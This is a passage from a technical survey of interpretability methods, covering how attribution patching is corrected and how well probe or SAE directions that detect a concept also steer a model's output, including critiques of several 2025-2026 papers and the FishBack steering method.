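In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer responsible for the indirect effect gives 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The combined score is 1.10/11 = 0.10. This score equals the true effect only by coincidence, because of the numbers used here, but it is large enough for a researcher to notice the neuron.

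The evidence that cancellation causes the misses is mixed. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that the plain method badly underrated and GradDrop recovered. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if cancellation caused the misses. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred between indirect routes.

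### How much do these fixes help?

The two fixes together make up AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by estimated effect, patched them in that order, and counted how many forward passes it took to find the ones with the largest true effects. They compared this with two other methods, one that patched random subsets of components and one that patched whole blocks of components and then looked inside the most promising ones.

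Plain attribution patching beat all of these alternatives, and the fixes improved it further. In the attention test reported in detail, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop helped less on averages over many prompts than on single prompts, because different paths cancel on different prompts. The method was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated, so it doesn't depend entirely on carefully matched pairs. But the tests covered only a few prompt pairs, and only small components, which are the easier case.

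A researcher can also estimate how large an effect the ranking might have missed. Kramár and colleagues did this by patching random subsets of the components outside the top 1,024 and comparing the average effect of subsets that contained a given component with that of subsets that didn't. The difference gives an upper confidence bound on the component's effect, provided that effects roughly add up when several components change together.

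### Following the slope along the path

A more general remedy is to measure the slope at several points between h and h̃. As with the Jacobian, the average slope along the straight line between them gives the exact effect:

m(h̃) − m(h) = δᵀ ∫₀¹ ∇m(h + tδ) dt

Integrated gradients approximates this integral with S evaluations of the gradient. Another option is to stay at h and add the second-order term of the Taylor series:

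m(h̃) − m(h) ≈ δᵀ∇m(h) + ½ δᵀ∇²m(h) δ

where ∇²m is the matrix of second derivatives. The software never has to build this matrix, because differentiating the number δᵀ∇m(h) once more gives the product ∇²m(h)δ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use this correction, and also a version that divides the path into K steps and corrects each one. Applied to the saturated attention weight, the methods give:

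| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | −0.020 |
| With the second-order term | −0.098 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.920 |
| Integrated gradients, ten midpoints | −0.881 |
| True change | −0.878 |

The second derivative at x = 6 shows that the curve is getting steeper, but not how steep it will become.

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from how later layers respond, rather than from the patched component. The second derivative of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting only for the neuron's own curvature made the estimates far worse. They conclude, correctly, that local fixes such as AtP\* are incomplete. However, recomputing the softmax, as AtP\* does, accounts exactly for one large nonlinearity, while a single second-order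 term recovers only about a tenth of the change in the example.

They tested the methods on naming the person who receives an object, completing facts, and naming a later year. The errors below are averages over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Gradient | Second-order | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
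|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The single second-order correction more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M, where the patches moved the activations too far for the Taylor series to be accurate. Using five steps reduced the error to below that of the plain gradient.

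The factual task corrupted the prompt by replacing a token with a random one, while the names task only swapped a name. A random replacement can change the activations much more, so the factual task itself isn't necessarily harder for gradients.

The factual errors remain oddly large, though. With enough points, integrated gradients must converge on the exact effect, and so must second-order steps, whose error bound is proportional to 1/K². Yet both still have an error of about 41% on Gemma-2-2B, and going from one second-order step to five barely reduced it. Either the response bends too sharply for ten gradients to capture, or the estimates and the reference patches measured slightly different changes.

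### When is a correction worth its cost?

Plain attribution patching estimates the effects of all components from one backward pass. The second-order term and integrated gradients need separate calculations for each component. Zhang and Wang put the compute for the second-order correction at about three times that of a backward pass, whereas a real patch takes one forward pass. By that count, measuring a component's effect exactly takes less compute than correcting the estimate.

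The same objection applies to their reliability score, which divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate:

R = |½ δᵀ∇²m(h) δ| / |δᵀ∇m(h)|

In the attention example, R is about 4, a clear warning even though the correction fails. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. But calculating R requires the second-order term for every component, so R is more useful for explaining errors than for saving compute.

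Their claim that integrated gradients is infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more also looks doubtful. They estimate that ten points per head would take about 25 GPU-days per task, but they ran five second-order steps on Llama-3.1-8B, which by their own count needs the same number of backward passes.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) take the more practical approach of actually patching a few components and using the observed errors to correct the other estimates. This works because many components' errors on the same prompt have the same sign. The researchers patch a sample of components with both large and small estimates, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use their remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

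They use the median because a single unusual component can distort the mean. If the errors of five components are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 6, shifting every estimate by the median, 1.1, reduces the total absolute error from 10.1 to 5.4. Shifting by the mean, 2.02, reduces it only to about 8.0, because the error of 6 raises the mean and the other four estimates are shifted too far.

With 256 exact patches per layer, the correction lowered the average error for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same running time on exactly patching only the components with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%. The sample has to be representative. Reusing errors from only the components with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled the error on two of the three Gemma tasks.

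The gradient estimates were already very accurate in some of these settings. On subject-verb agreement in Gemma-2-9B, exactly patching 32 of a layer's 14,336 neurons brought the total error below 1% of the total effect. This is consistent with Nanda's finding that the method works well for small components. Both approaches identified nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so the correction adds little for someone who only needs a shortlist.

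Errors can also recur across prompts. On factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in attention heads' estimated average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any exact patches on the new prompts. But on the names task, the same procedure raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured mainly heads with large estimates.

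### Changing the gradient instead

Relevance patching (RelP, 2025) still needs only a single backward pass, but it replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind the R-lens. One of the propagation rules treats the normalization scale as a constant. In the earlier normalization example, this predicts a change of (0, 3)/3 − (3, 0)/3 = (−1, 1), which is exact because h and h̃ have the same length. This suggests that such rules could help with residual-stream patches whose effects are poorly predicted by ordinary gradients.

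However, relevance rules can be better for estimating the effect of removing an activation and worse for estimating the effect of adjusting it. In the earlier Swish example, the frozen slope at x = 2 gives the exact change when x falls to 0. But when x falls only to 1, the output changes by −1.031, and the true slope's estimate of −1.091 is closer than the frozen slope's −0.881.

Another method, GIM, changes how gradients pass through the softmax. In Zhang and Wang's comparison, it estimated the effects of individual components less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On GPT-2's names task, its error was 54.7%, three times that of the unmodified gradient. However, GIM's developers had a different goal. They wanted to find a circuit, a set of connected components that reproduces the model's behaviour by itself.

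The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) scores methods on how faithful their circuits are to the full model. A method can score well without estimating individual effects accurately, because a circuit also depends on how its components work together. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate individual estimates don't guarantee a faithful circuit. These methods therefore have no single ranking. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on Gemma-2-9B, the correction from exact patches estimated individual effects more accurately than the second-order methods and integrated gradients at the settings they tested.

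A ranking of components can be useful even when the estimated effect sizes are wrong. On GPT-2's names task, plain attribution patching found 95% of the 20 most important heads, despite an average error of 18% on the top five components. The second-order correction found all 20. It also moved one head, which the gradient had underestimated by a factor of 4.4, from 27th place to 12th, closer to its true rank of 7th.

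### Why a direction can be right when the size is wrong

A similar question is whether choosing a steering direction requires an accurate prediction of the KL divergence. Wang and colleagues look for the step δ that changes a concept score by a chosen amount ρ while changing the output distribution as little as possible. They predict this divergence with ½δᵀGδ and derive how short the step must be for the prediction to be reliable.

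Let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of G that they keep. The prediction is then at least ½λ_min‖δ‖². Let C be a constant such that the error of the prediction is never more than C‖δ‖³ in the region of interest. The error is guaranteed to stay below a fraction η of the prediction if

C‖δ‖³ ≤ η · ½λ_min‖δ‖²,  that is,  ‖δ‖ ≤ ηλ_min / (2C)

They compared this critical radius with actual steps in a synthetic softmax model, where they could also compute the best direction. The table shows medians over 300 cases for each of three model sizes. The last column is the KL divergence from steering that ignores G, divided by the KL divergence from steering along the direction computed from G.

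| Model size | Step length ÷ critical radius | Cosine with the best direction | Relative KL divergence without G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1,183 | 0.997 | 2.39 |
| Small | 82 | 1.000 | 1.58 |
| Medium | 288 | 1.000 | 1.80 |

The steps were far outside the guaranteed range, but the directions were almost exactly right. One reason is that the guarantee covers the worst case. If the eigenvalues of G are 1 and 0.0001, the less sensitive direction makes the radius 10,000 times smaller than it would be for the sensitive direction alone.

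Even an inaccurate prediction can identify the best direction, because the choice depends only on how the candidates compare. If the true KL divergence is 1.5 times the predicted value for every step that achieves the desired concept change, the step with the lowest predicted divergence is still the best one. The prediction picks the wrong direction only if its relative error differs between candidates. For small concept changes, the error in the step grows with ρ² while the step grows with ρ, so the angle between the computed and best directions shrinks as ρ does.

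A cosine of 0.997 doesn't necessarily mean that the extra cost is small. If δ* is the best step under the quadratic model, any other step with the same predicted concept change has an excess cost of

½(δ − δ*)ᵀG(δ − δ*)

Suppose the best step lies entirely along the direction with eigenvalue 0.0001, and the computed step has an additional component along the direction with eigenvalue 1. At a cosine of 0.997, that component has 0.6% of the best step's squared length. But it adds 60 times the divergence the best step causes, because the output is 10,000 times as sensitive along that direction. If the sensitivities were reversed, the error would be negligible. Wang and colleagues say that cosine similarity is the wrong diagnostic for this reason. The last column of the table is better evidence because it compares actual output changes, although it doesn't show how close the computed direction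 came to the lowest possible divergence.

The synthetic test used a small concept change, ρ = 0.1, and a real transformer's response may bend more sharply. In case c of the toy model, a method that uses only the starting slope cannot detect that moving along h₃ raises A's logit. Wang and colleagues nevertheless kept the starting Jacobian for all 30 steps of each intervention on their 8-billion-parameter models. Recomputing it at every step took about 30 times as much compute and gave less accurate results, which they attribute to noise in the repeated estimates.

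## Does a direction that detects a concept also change the output?

A probe score or feature coordinate can track a concept almost perfectly even when moving the activation along the same direction barely changes the output or pushes it the wrong way. Neither metric estimates an effect on the output, whereas a gradient does, though its estimate may be inaccurate.

### What a detector learns

A linear probe scores an activation h by wᵀh, and training adjusts w so that the score separates texts with a concept from texts without it. The loss depends on the activations and labels but not on the weights of the later layers, so training doesn't favour a w with a large Jw, the first-order change in the output from adding w to h.

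Suppose we add noise to the earlier French example. French text raises both h₁ and h₂ by 2 on average, and the French logit rises by 1 for each unit of h₂ but does not depend on h₁. For other reasons, h₁ varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 and h₂ with a standard deviation of 2. If this variation is Gaussian and independent, the best linear detector weights each entry by its mean difference divided by its variance, which gives 8 for h₁ and 0.5 for h₂. A difference in means weights the two entries equally.

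| Direction, scaled to length 1 | Detection (AUROC) | French logit per unit of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear detector, (0.998, 0.062) | 0.998 | 0.062 |
| Difference in means, (0.707, 0.707) | 0.915 | 0.707 |

AUROC is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. The direction with the higher AUROC has less than a tenth of the other direction's effect on the output, because it relies on the cleaner of two signals, while the later layers rely on the noisier one.

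A probe can even put weight on an entry that contains no information about the concept. If h₃ has the same noise as h₂, then h₂ − h₃ is a cleaner detector than h₂ alone. Steering along that direction also lowers h₃, regardless of what later layers use h₃ for.

Real activations have thousands of entries, so there are usually many directions that detect a concept well. Shafran and Geva found that difference-in-means directions had more capacity than probes, and that probes confined to high-capacity directions still detected concepts almost as well. The gap between detecting a concept and changing the output also appears within a single vector. In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, the part of a concept vector with most of its variance had almost no effect on the model's answer.

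### Detection and steering on the same concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of how well directions detect a concept and how well they change the output. It tested both on 500 concepts taken from SAE feature labels, using two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Supervised methods had 144 training texts per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained the concept, and the Gemma model wrote those that didn't.

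The detection test used new texts, including difficult negatives that use a related word with a different meaning. For the steering test, the researchers intervened while the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. They tried 14 intervention strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and evaluated it on the other half. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

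| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The probe and the difference in means detect the concept about equally well, but the difference in means steers more than twice as well. The two SAE rows are a cleaner test because they differ only in how the researchers chose the feature. Choosing the feature that best separates the training texts improves detection a lot and makes steering slightly worse.

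Training a vector on the output doesn't guarantee good steering, since the supervised steering vector was trained to make texts with the concept more probable and still has the lowest steering score. ReFT-r1 uses one vector w for both detection and steering. Its detection score is wᵀh, with negative values set to zero. Its intervention adds w multiplied by the average of the k highest detection scores in the text. Training raises the probability of texts with the concept under this intervention and penalizes detection scores outside the top k. ReFT-r1's results show that one direction can detect a concept well and steer fairly well.

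The high detection scores are less impressive than they look. A classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, reached 0.914. Because different models wrote the positive and negative training texts, a probe could also lower its training loss by detecting which model wrote a text. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the positives and the difficult negatives, so the difficult negatives penalize this shortcut somewhat. A direction that partly represents GPT-4o-mini's style would be a poor way to make Gemma write about a concept.

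The low scores for SAEs partly reflect bad labels, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to select and label features, which brought SAEs close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method, on the same benchmark. They also report that the features had surprisingly strong effects on their labelled concepts when the pipeline used only its interpretability-based components. Evidence about what a feature represents can therefore help to find features that steer the model, even though the best detector in AxBench wasn't the best choice for steering.

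### Scoring features by their effect

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes separate scores for what activates an SAE feature and what the feature does to the output. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's direction. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20.

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increase the feature's coefficient by ten times the largest coefficient of any feature on that prompt. They then take the highest-ranked token from the list, with rank r and probability p, and compute

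P = (1 − r/V) p,  S_out = P_after − P_before

where V is the size of the vocabulary. So they define the intervention in feature coordinates and measure its result as a change in the output distribution. The rank hardly matters, because Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and even rank 1,000 reduces the score by only 0.4%. On a neutral prompt, where the listed tokens start with almost no probability, S_out is close to the probability of a single token after the intervention.

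This makes the score easy to compute but narrow. A feature that spreads its effect evenly over 20 synonyms can score at most 0.05, and a feature that suppresses tokens scores about zero. The step is also far too large for a Jacobian to predict its effect reliably. As the formulas are written, the intervention drops the dictionary's error term.

Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random features per layer in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and features in between scored low on both. Features rarely scored high on both.

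One feature at layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write fluently about hair.

The "primary" feature still changes the output by promoting what usually follows "primary", much as the month feature studied by Chalnev and colleagues promoted years. The output score misses this because its target tokens come from the logit lens, which ignores the later layers' responses. A low output score can therefore mean that a feature has little effect, or that it has an effect its logit-lens tokens don't predict. The second is especially likely in early layers, where more of the effect passes through later blocks.

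Without any selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained 0.5 to 0.6 of the listed tokens on average. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the selection and the evaluation used the same token lists. The AxBench test is more independent, since a language model judges the text:

| SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
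|---|---|---|
| Reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper claims a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly right compared with the AxBench figures. But in Arad and colleagues' own runs, selecting features improved the score by a factor of only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the gain over AxBench must come from other differences in how they steered or evaluated. Discarding a feature presumably also removes its concept from the average, so the selected features may cover easier concepts than the full benchmark.

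*Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a broader filter. It first keeps the 300 features whose activation frequency differs most between task prompts and neutral prompts. It then clamps each feature and adds up the absolute changes in all output probabilities:

δ = Σ_i |p′_i − p_i|

The filter discards features with δ below 0.01, which move less than 0.5% of the probability. It tests only whether the output changes, not whether it changes as desired. It therefore needs no list of target tokens, and it would keep the "primary" feature if that feature moved enough probability to "school".

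Activation statistics remain useful for narrowing the search for features to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal. But it also finds that features similar to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, perhaps because the dictionary has split one concept among them.

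### Detecting invented places

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly distinguished the two groups on questions it wasn't trained on. Yet the model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

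Adding the difference-in-means direction, which also separated the groups perfectly, made the model refuse less often. Amplifying an SAE feature that activates on unfamiliar names, by a factor of up to 50, didn't change how often the model refused. These failures are good evidence that, at least in this model, a near-perfect detector can be useless for controlling the output.

The paper's main measurement is weaker. Galeone and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.12 between a "detection" direction and a "refusal" direction, both built from rows of the unembedding matrix. The detection direction is the average row for cautious openings like "Unfortunately" minus the average for confident ones like "Paris". The refusal direction contrasts words like "cannot" with words like "Yes". They found similar cosines, from 0.12 to 0.20, in four models and took this as a sign of a general pattern.

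But the lists for the two directions share three tokens. "I" is on the positive side of both, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If all the unembedding rows were equally long and orthogonal, these overlaps alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Real rows aren't that regular, but the small positive value may largely reflect the choice of words.

A small cosine doesn't show that a direction lacks control over the output, because perpendicular directions can have the same effect on it. Galeone and colleagues also conclude that the cosine doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered. In one of their examples, a single direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped JSON in code fences, but a detector built from activations was nearly perpendicular to that direction. Llama-3.2-1B also had a low cosine, 0.20, but it refused all the questions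 about invented things.

One attempt to combine detection and control was to rotate the detection direction 15° towards refusal. On new questions, this raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones. These increases are relative to no intervention, not to the unrotated direction. In a smaller test, the unrotated direction produced refusals on 17 of 20 questions and the rotated one on 18. The results therefore show that the rotated direction increases refusals, but not that the rotation helped.

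### One feature with many effects

A feature can also affect the output strongly without having a single effect that a label could describe. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* removes the same feature from the activation in many contexts and collects the resulting logit changes, which would all point in nearly the same direction if the feature had a consistent effect. Such consistency was rare in three kinds of SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

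Hoang and colleagues distinguish "value-like" features, tied to stable information such as a city's country, from "pointer-like" features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one task, the prompt gives a random sequence of words followed by "enlarged", then later repeats the sequence, so the model should answer "enlarged". A feature that helps with this copying should make "enlarged" more likely in this prompt and a different word more likely in the next. Its average effect on any particular token could therefore be close to zero, even though copying depends on it in every prompt.

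The effects of pointer-like features were mostly diffuse, so no small set of directions described them. The effects of value-like features more often had a low-dimensional structure, but usually with several directions instead of one. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers selected the features. They chose value-like features by testing whether intervening on them could change a city's country in the model's answer, which favours features with an organized effect on the output. They found pointer-like candidates by checking which features were active just before the answer.

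For such features, a single steering vector or an average effect is the wrong summary. A researcher can instead measure how much the intervention changes the logit of the token that the operation should produce in each prompt, such as "enlarged", and average those changes across prompts.

### A change that uses the wrong route

The opposite error is to find that a direction strongly affects the output and conclude that the model normally uses it that way. In the linear network by Makelov and colleagues, for example, the patch activated a dormant entry with the signal from an entry that had no effect on the output.

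Makelov and colleagues consider such patches unfaithful because they use directions that later layers ignore. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a published reply in which other researchers object that a genuine representation can also lie partly in such directions. For example, if a concept always moves h₁ and h₂ together and later layers use only h₂, patching along (1, 1)/√2 reproduces the model's normal behaviour, although half of the direction's squared length comes from h₁, which has no effect. An ignored component therefore doesn't make a patch misleading by itself, because it also matters whether h₂ normally changes with the concept.

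Sutter and colleagues show that the problem can arise even when no direction is ignored or dormant. They study distributed alignment search, which trains a change of coordinates so that swapping one coordinate between two prompts alters the output as a hypothesis predicts. Their example uses the deliberately absurd hypothesis that a verb should be singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman", which isn't a rule of English and shouldn't be one that a competent model follows.

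Let g be a unit direction that separates the two genders and n a perpendicular one that controls whether the verb is plural. Suppose the activations of two prompts differ by D along g and not at all along n. If the search may only rotate the coordinates, it patches along a unit vector u = cos θ g + sin θ n. This moves the activation along n by

D sin θ cos θ

which is at most D/2. A general invertible linear map can read the difference along g but write it along g + βn, which moves the activation along n by βD. Because β can be as large as necessary, even a small difference in gender can change the verb.

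The method must also leave the verb alone when both prompts have the same gender. Let D_min be the smallest difference between the genders along g, and S the largest difference within one gender. If M is the largest movement along n needed to change any prompt's verb, and m is a movement that is safe for all of them, the map needs

βD_min > M and βS < m

Some β satisfies both if m/S > M/D_min. This is essentially the condition in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. When it holds, some linear map passes every swap test whether or not the model connects gender with verb number.

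They found such maps in practice. In Pythia-1B, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made gender control the verb. With the same type of map in Llama-3.1-8B, they appeared to find the "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition, which other researchers had thought the model might plausibly use. For "27 and 64", swapping in the value from a sum without a carry changed the answer from 91 to 81.

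To check the second result, Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map used. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces of the same size. The subspace therefore contributes little to accuracy, though they note that self-repair could hide some of its role. They could also train the map to link the carry signal to changes other than 10. No method of carrying would produce those changes, so the link probably comes from the trained map.

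They also moved activations around within the subspace and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, the prompts already lay in the regions that produced their verb forms. For gender and for carrying, the two groups of prompts differed along one diagonal, but the output changed only along the other. In these two cases, the prompts didn't differ along the direction that controlled the output, so the intervention must have added that difference. This is stronger evidence of a false link than perpendicular directions alone, which would be weak evidence because a good detector can be perpendicular to a direction that controls the same behaviour.

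### What a feature coordinate can establish

If a coordinate reliably separates prompts about real and invented places, the activation contains information that a linear readout can use. This is enough for a monitor that flags questions about invented places, whether or not changing the coordinate would change the output, as long as the separation also holds for new kinds of questions.

To show that a direction controls refusal, we need to measure how it changes the refusal tokens relative to other likely tokens on several prompts, and compare that change with the effect of random directions of the same length. Total KL divergence wouldn't be enough, because it can also rise when the direction only changes how the answer is worded.

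To show that the model itself uses the coordinate to decide whether to refuse, a researcher needs to test the coordinate within its normal range. They could take a question about an invented place that the model refuses to answer, and replace only this coordinate with its value from a matched question about a real place. A drop in refusals would be evidence that the model normally uses the coordinate, provided that the part of the change that affects the output also differs between the two original activations. If the output stays the same, the model may not use the coordinate, or it may have other copies of the same information.

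## Do interventions designed with these metrics work better?

If G measures how much a step disturbs the output, then of two steps that change a concept equally, the one with the smaller value under G should cause less unintended change. This is a harder test of G than predicting the effects of random vectors, because minimizing G selects for directions whose effect on the output G underestimates.

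### The cheapest step for a given concept change

Wang and colleagues used G to design a steering method called FishBack. They read a concept from the normalized final stream λ with a linear score βᵀλ, where β is a difference in means. With J_λ again as the derivative of λ with respect to h, the gradient of the score at the activation is q = J_λᵀβ. A small step δ changes the score by about qᵀδ, so for a desired change ρ, the step with the lowest predicted KL divergence has to

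minimize ½ δᵀGδ subject to qᵀδ = ρ

At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, Gδ, has to be parallel to q. Otherwise, a small movement at right angles to q would lower the cost and leave the score unchanged. So Gδ = νq for some number ν, and the constraint determines ν:

δ* = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

With a flat metric, G is the identity and the step is ρq/‖q‖². Suppose the true G is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and q = (1, 1). Both directions raise the score equally, but the output is more sensitive to the first. The flat metric gives the step (0.5, 0.5)ρ, which changes the output by 1.25ρ². The best step is (0.1, 0.9)ρ, which changes it by 0.45ρ², so ignoring G changes the output 2.8 times as much for the same increase in score. If q pointed along only one of the two directions, the two steps would be identical. Correcting the metric therefore helps only if the concept can be changed along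 several directions with different sensitivities.

The formula minimizes how far the whole distribution moves, including the intended change. For it to also minimize the off-target change, every pair of concept tokens must have the same odds. If "runs" is three times as likely as "run", then "builds" must be three times as likely as "build". The KL divergence then splits into one term for the concept and another for everything else. For a given concept change, the first term is constant, so the step that minimizes the total also minimizes the second term. Real models satisfy this condition only approximately.

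### From the formula to a usable step

In GPT-2 Small, the largest eigenvalue of G was typically about 50 to 95 million times the smallest, depending on the layer. Multiplying by G⁻¹ divides each component of q by its eigenvalue, so the step would be very long and mostly along directions in which movement is estimated to have almost no effect. The quadratic estimate is unreliable for steps that long. Wang and colleagues therefore use (G + ηI)⁻¹q, with η equal to the median positive eigenvalue. This hardly affects components with eigenvalues far above η, while those with eigenvalues far below it are divided by roughly η instead of a number close to zero. Because η scales with G, measuring activations in different units doesn't change the result.

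In the 8-billion-parameter models, they approximate G by its 50 leading eigenvectors. They multiply G by 70 random vectors, which requires only Jacobian products. The results lie mostly in the space of the leading eigenvectors, because G stretches those the most. Restricting G to this space leaves a 70 × 70 matrix, which is small enough to diagonalize. The procedure is equivalent to about 280 partial forward passes for each activation they steer, so repeating it for every token of a long text would take a lot of compute.

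The step that they apply also differs from δ*. Let q̂ be the unit vector along q, and d̂ the unit vector along the part of the solution at right angles to q. They use

c q̂ + √(1 − c²) d̂

with c fixed at 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models. Their reason is that the solution may have such a small component along q that the concept changes too slowly. This was a real problem in GPT-2 Small, where the median cosine between the solution and q was as low as 0.13. In the larger models, however, the median cosines were between 0.68 and 0.87, so setting c to 0.5 turned the step further away from q than the formula recommends. The experiments therefore test a step that uses the correction from G, but not the optimum itself.

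### FishBack against other steering methods

The test used three changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". Wang and colleagues selected passages of web text where the model's three most likely next tokens were all verb forms from the relevant pairs, with a combined probability of at least 0.7. They steered each prediction until the target forms had 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pairs' total probability, and measured the off-target KL at each point. Comparing methods at the same concept change is important because a method could otherwise score well just by steering weakly.

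The table shows each method's off-target KL divided by FishBack's, as medians over cases. It covers all four tested layers of GPT-2 Small, but only the early and middle layers of the other two models.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA (difference in means) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd (difference between two prompts) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI (linear probes) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
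| ReFT (trained edits) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery (fitted affine map) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Best of these five in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack with a flat metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the metric. In the other comparisons, FishBack also has the advantage of recomputing the gradient q for each passage and updating it over 30 steps, while the five baselines follow a fixed direction. In GPT-2 Small, the flat version came closer to FishBack than any baseline did, so a large part of FishBack's advantage there may come from recomputing the gradient.

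These are medians, and individual cases varied a lot. Difference-in-means steering caused less off-target change than FishBack in about 30% of cases in each model. The best baseline for each case, chosen in hindsight, did so about a third of the time.

### How far does this evidence go?

FishBack minimizes an approximation of the KL divergence, and the experiment scores each method on a similar quantity, the KL divergence over a subset of tokens. None of the baselines aims to minimize the KL divergence. The experiment shows that the approximation is still useful for steps large enough to change the predicted verb form. It only measures the next token, so it doesn't show that the model writes better text.

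Wang and colleagues argue that three concepts are enough because they can prove that the flat metric never gives a lower quadratic cost. But a proof about the quadratic cost can't establish how much the correction helps with real steps. Verb forms are also unusually convenient concepts, since each comes with a list of token pairs. Defining the intended change would be much harder for politeness or refusal.

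The choice of passages makes the off-target measure less informative than it seems. Wang and colleagues' selection rule guarantees that the concept tokens have at least 70% of the probability in the test passages, although they link the measure to their theorem by saying that this share is small. Off-target KL therefore covers only the remaining 30% or less. If steering replaced "build" with "maintains" instead of "builds", the change of verb might not show up in the measure at all.

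Each comparison excludes cases where either method missed the target, which is a particular problem for Qwen. At Qwen's early and middle layers, FishBack reached 68% to 75% of targets, but the flat version reached only 23% to 36%. The ratio of 2.45 is based on 165 of 600 cases. The flat version's failures are also surprising, because q is by definition the direction in which the concept score initially rises fastest per unit of distance. They may come from the step sizes or from the slope changing along the way, rather than from ignoring G. For ActAdd, the exclusions probably make FishBack's advantage look smaller than it is, because ActAdd reached only 13% of targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, and these were presumably the easier ones.

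### Why does the gain disappear in late layers?

At layers about three quarters of the way through the two larger models, the advantage over the flat metric was no longer significant. Across all baselines, 3 of 36 comparisons at these layers were significant after correction for multiple tests, compared with 58 of 71 at the early and middle layers.

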